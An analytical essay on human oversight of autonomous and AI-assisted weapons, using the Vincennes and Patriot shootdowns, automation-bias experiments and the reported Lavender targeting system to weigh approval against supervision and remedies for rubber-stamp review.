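In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modeled it on the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their warships. The 1972 agreement required ships to keep clear of one another, prohibited simulated attacks, and brought the two navies together every year to discuss complaints. A new version could set minimum distances for autonomous ships and aircraft, require them to signal that nobody is steering, and give governments a channel for explaining an accident.

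The great powers may find this easier to accept than a ban, because they could keep their weapons. Gubrud doubted that states could negotiate detailed rules for armed machines near one another, but the 1972 agreement shows that rivals can at least agree on such rules for crewed ships. An explanation that arrives after an hour won't stop a 30-second exchange, but it could still keep a government from ordering a second attack in revenge, which may be the decision that turns an accident into a war.

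A military can also build a circuit breaker into its own weapons without a treaty. An autonomous ship could fire at most two shots before a person has to approve more, or it could shoot down missiles but never attack the ship that launched them. The second rule is better for defence, because two shots would not stop 64 drones. It would also keep the ship from joining an exchange of attacks, although the ship would remain under fire until a person allowed it to shoot back. RAND recommends that, before a new system or way of fighting enters a conflict, planners assess whether it could cause escalation.

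The main reply to fears of a flash war is that a fast defence can also calm a crisis. If an automatic gun destroys a missile before it hits a ship, no sailors die and the government has less reason to retaliate at once. The government can then find out whether the launch was deliberate, speak to the other side, and consult its allies. If the gun waits for approval and the missile kills 200 people, leaders have much less time to do this and face much more public anger.

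Something like this happened in April 2024, when Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and Israel waited five days before replying with a limited strike. Iran had given some warning and the United States was urging restraint, so it is hard to say how much the defence contributed to Israel's response. But Israel's government would have found it much harder to wait if the attack had killed hundreds of its citizens. The calm didn't last, and the two countries were openly at war in June 2025.

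A government with a good defence can also become bolder, because it expects to suffer less if a crisis turns into a war. And the argument that automatic defences give leaders time applies only to weapons that stop an attack. As Altmann and Sauer point out, some automatic defences also fire at the source of an attack, which can kill a launcher's crew before anyone has asked why it fired. An army that wants to give its leaders time would let software shoot down the missile but have a person decide whether to attack the launcher.

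## What human operators and supervisors catch and miss

Keeping a person in or on the loop prevents a mistake only if that person notices it in time. Trained crews with good equipment have failed to do so under both arrangements. The best-documented cases come from air defence.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. An operator on the ship checked the plane's identification signal but picked up a military code, probably from a fighter still on the ground, and reported the plane as an F-14. The captain decided to fire seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane. Two missiles hit it, and all 290 people on board died.

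When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, there was a human in the loop throughout and the ship's sensor data were accurate. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner was climbing steadily, but the sailor relaying information about aircraft kept reporting that it was descending towards the ship. A navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the sailor was sure he was watching an attack, he may have misperceived information that didn't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but didn't, because he trusted the people making the reports. The captain was mostly watching Iranian gunboats and had less than a minute for the final decision.

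The computer may have contributed too. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that when the captain asked about the plane by its track number, his crew correctly answered that the track was descending. But the system had reassigned that number to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. So the crew misread some correct data and also received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. Better training might help with the misreading, but reassigning track numbers this way is a design fault.

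*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of people wrongly distrusting a machine, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. That seems to overstate what Aegis did. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. It showed a climbing plane with a civilian signal, which Iranian fighters could also send, and the crew had to work out what kind of plane it was.

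The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, is a better example of misplaced trust. He judged the plane was an airliner because it was climbing gradually and gave off none of an F-14's electronic emissions. He didn't tell the Vincennes's crew, because he assumed their more advanced radar gave them a better picture than his.

A stop button would not have helped, because the missiles already needed the captain's order and he would have had the same false reports when deciding whether to press it. A correct altitude reading might have helped, though the reviewers disagreed about how much. Crowe doubted that it would have been decisive, because the plane was approaching and hadn't answered warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal.

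### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that one aircraft had been mistaken for a radar-seeking missile and the other for a ballistic missile. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had been trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

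With so many friendly flights, a worrying share of the alarms will be false even if the software is excellent. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about two false alarms. Since there were nine real missiles, two alarms out of eleven, or 18%, would be false. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure for the share of Patriot engagements in which the batteries attacked their own side. An operator could therefore have good reason to doubt a particular alarm, even knowing that the software almost never mistook a plane for a missile.

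The crews had little information to base such doubts on. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

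Pressing a stop button before the launch could have saved either aircraft, but nobody had a clear reason to press it. A second radar's view of the aircraft would have given the crew a reason. A short wait might also have helped, because a plane that briefly looks like a missile may stop looking like one when the pilot turns.

These also may not have been purely failures of supervision. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, by John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s. The board's public summary doesn't say which mode either battery was in. But the training would have weakened human control in either mode, since an operator who approves whatever the software recommends adds little more control than one who watches it fire.

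The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or deaths. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which could have prevented the shootdowns. In a heavier attack, though, the extra time operators would take might let a missile through.

### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

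Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that accidents like these belong to a longer trend. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined well-known failures, including Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. The Patriot crews did badly on all of the paper's three tests for meaningful human control: whether operators understood how the system chose targets and where it was weak, whether they understood the situation around them, and whether they could question the system's choices instead of just trusting them.

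They conclude that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced human control over specific attacks. They also think this practice sets a bad precedent for what governments will accept as meaningful control of autonomous weapons.

The first claim is convincing for the systems that failed. But a study of famous failures can't show how often crews overruled a bad classification, because those cases seldom make the news. The second claim depends on what governments do with the precedent. They could accept weak supervision of a ship's gun without accepting it for attacks on trucks, but the British minister's 2013 remark about people setting the parameters of automatic defences gives some reason to worry.

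### What experiments show

We can't learn from accidents how often people follow bad advice, because nobody counts the times they reject it. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military planes from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden planes. They then usually received advice and could change their answer.

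The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training, and made the advice right or wrong at random. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

People who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, they changed them about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often if the AI was described as well tested. Their knowledge and experience of AI mattered more. Those with the least changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, those with a little more 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

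That is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI was sometimes right. The result for the best-informed people also probably comes from a small group, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate from their model that when the AI was wrong, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the comparison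 group would follow it.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

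The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and so had no advice to reject. Each cadet had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so there should have been about 519 easier rounds with advice in total, and the paper analyses 516.

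An online survey can't show how officers behave after a night without sleep, when a superior wants a quick answer, or when waiting might get their own soldiers killed. The cadets took about 12 minutes to finish and risked nothing by being wrong. The AI was also wrong far more often than any system an army would be likely to use, which may have kept the cadets alert. Above all, the experiment measured whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when nothing prompts them. Failing to act is the more likely mistake for a supervisor with a stop button, so the results apply more to people in the loop than to people on it.

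### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 people, according to an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call (summarised in Fortune, 2024). The investigation was based on anonymous intelligence officers, one of whom said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

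The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. According to Ynetnews, the sources said this figure came from a random sample that the army checked before approving wide use of the system. If the sources are right, the army seems to have known roughly how often the software was wrong.

The army denied the central claim in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), saying that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree, since in both, software compiles information about people before a human approves an attack. They differ mainly on how carefully anyone checked the result.

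Outsiders have established little since then. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the British think tank RUSI concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems, though it thinks the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, say the reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the officers who set that level bear more responsibility than hurried analysts, but this doesn't tell us how good the analysts' checks were.

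If the 20-second checks did happen, machine speed didn't make them necessary. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each for ten minutes takes about 6,170 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in just over two weeks. Some targets would have moved in that time, and someone would have had to find them again before a strike. But analysts could have done most of the work of establishing who they were beforehand.

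A reviewer like this is in the loop but adds very little. Checking that a target is male catches only the women on the list. At an error rate of 10%, there would be 3,700 wrong names, and the check would miss every man among them. To catch those men, a reviewer would need to see the intelligence behind the score, have time to read it, and be free to reject the target. According to the investigation, the army didn't require officers to look at the raw intelligence.

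### A thousand proposed targets

If software proposes 1,000 targets and one person spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes 5.6 hours. If 2% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the reviewer still approves ten wrong strikes. The table varies these assumptions. The catch rates are guesses, because no experiment described here measured them for real targets.

| Time per target | Proposals that are wrong | Errors caught | Hours of review | Wrong strikes |
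|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2% | 25% | 5.6 | 15 |
| 20 seconds | 2% | 50% | 5.6 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 2% | 80% | 33 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 90% | 167 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 50% | 5.6 | 50 |

If these catch rates are about right, going from 20 seconds to two minutes would prevent six wrong strikes for 28 more hours of work. That is less than five hours for each strike prevented, which is very little work if the strike would have killed a family. Going from two minutes to ten would prevent only two more, and each would take 67 hours. An army would still have to decide whether it could delay its strikes that long.

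Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people may check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 10% of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80% of those, 20 wrong strikes remain. If the software improves until only 2% are wrong, but the reviewer grows complacent and catches only 10% of those, 18 remain.

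Reviewers also reject some valid targets. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 valid proposals loses 49 valid targets while preventing ten wrong strikes. A commander will probably hear about the 49, because someone proposed each of those targets and may complain. The ten prevented strikes are harder to see, so the review may look more wasteful than it is.

### What might make checks work

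Several remedies could raise the catch rate, but the direct evidence for them is thin.

| Remedy | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer targets per person | The arithmetic above; people in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment leaned on advice more when the task was harder | Needs more staff or fewer attacks |
| Written reasons for each approval | A review cited by Kahn and colleagues favours designs that make people question and verify the output | Tired people may paste in the same reason each time |
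| Planted test cases | No direct test in the studies above, but they would measure the catch rate | A planted target must never reach a weapon |
| A minimum time per target | None in the studies above | People can wait without thinking |
| Better displays | The Vincennes, where the main screens couldn't show altitude in real time | Designers have to know what the crew will need |
| Training | The cadets' better results | The experiment didn't separate training from ability or experience with AI |

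The review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the software's explanations may increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. It is probably safer for reviewers to examine the evidence and record their own judgement before they see the software's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before receiving advice, but no group received the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

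The case for better displays is more concrete. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" next to each aircraft on the large screens the captain watched. This would have taken the crew no time, and the captain could have noticed the contradiction himself. It wouldn't have helped the Patriot crews, who had a wrong classification and too little other information to check it against.

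Planted cases would be especially useful because they show whether the other remedies work. If an army mixed 50 false targets into the 1,000 proposals and the reviewer caught 25, the reviewer's true catch rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves almost everything. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, since nearly 7% of the proposals they saw would be wrong instead of 2%. But the false targets would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or the test would measure the wrong skill.

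A minimum review time is the weakest remedy by itself. An officer without access to the underlying intelligence can spend ten minutes looking at a name and a score and learn nothing new. A minimum could still be useful alongside the other remedies, because it would keep a commander from quietly cutting the review to 20 seconds.

### Approval and supervision compared

We can't tell from the accidents which form of control works better, because there are too few of them and nobody knows how often crews of either kind correctly held their fire. But the two forms clearly differ when there are more targets than a person can check.

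Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 proposals has time to examine only 400 and catches half the errors among those. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never rejects a valid target.

| Result | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid targets attacked | 392 | 980 |
| Valid targets not attacked | 588 | 0 |
| Wrong strikes | 4 | 16 |

Supervision leads to 12 more wrong strikes than approval here, but if the targets were incoming missiles, approval would let 588 of them through. War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as an example of a task done less well with a human in the loop than without one.

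If the reviewer has time for all 1,000 targets and people are equally alert in both roles, both forms of control leave ten wrong strikes. But supervisors may be less alert, because they can miss an attack by doing nothing, while someone who has to approve each attack must at least respond to it. This is a reason to expect supervision to do somewhat worse even with enough time, though the experiments described here didn't test it.

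For attacks on the ground near civilians, approval is therefore the safer choice, as long as the army accepts that some targets must wait. If it instead tells the reviewer to decide on all 1,000 targets in the time needed to check 400, the reviewer can check 400 properly and approve the other 600 without checking them. That leaves 16 wrong strikes, the same number as under supervision.
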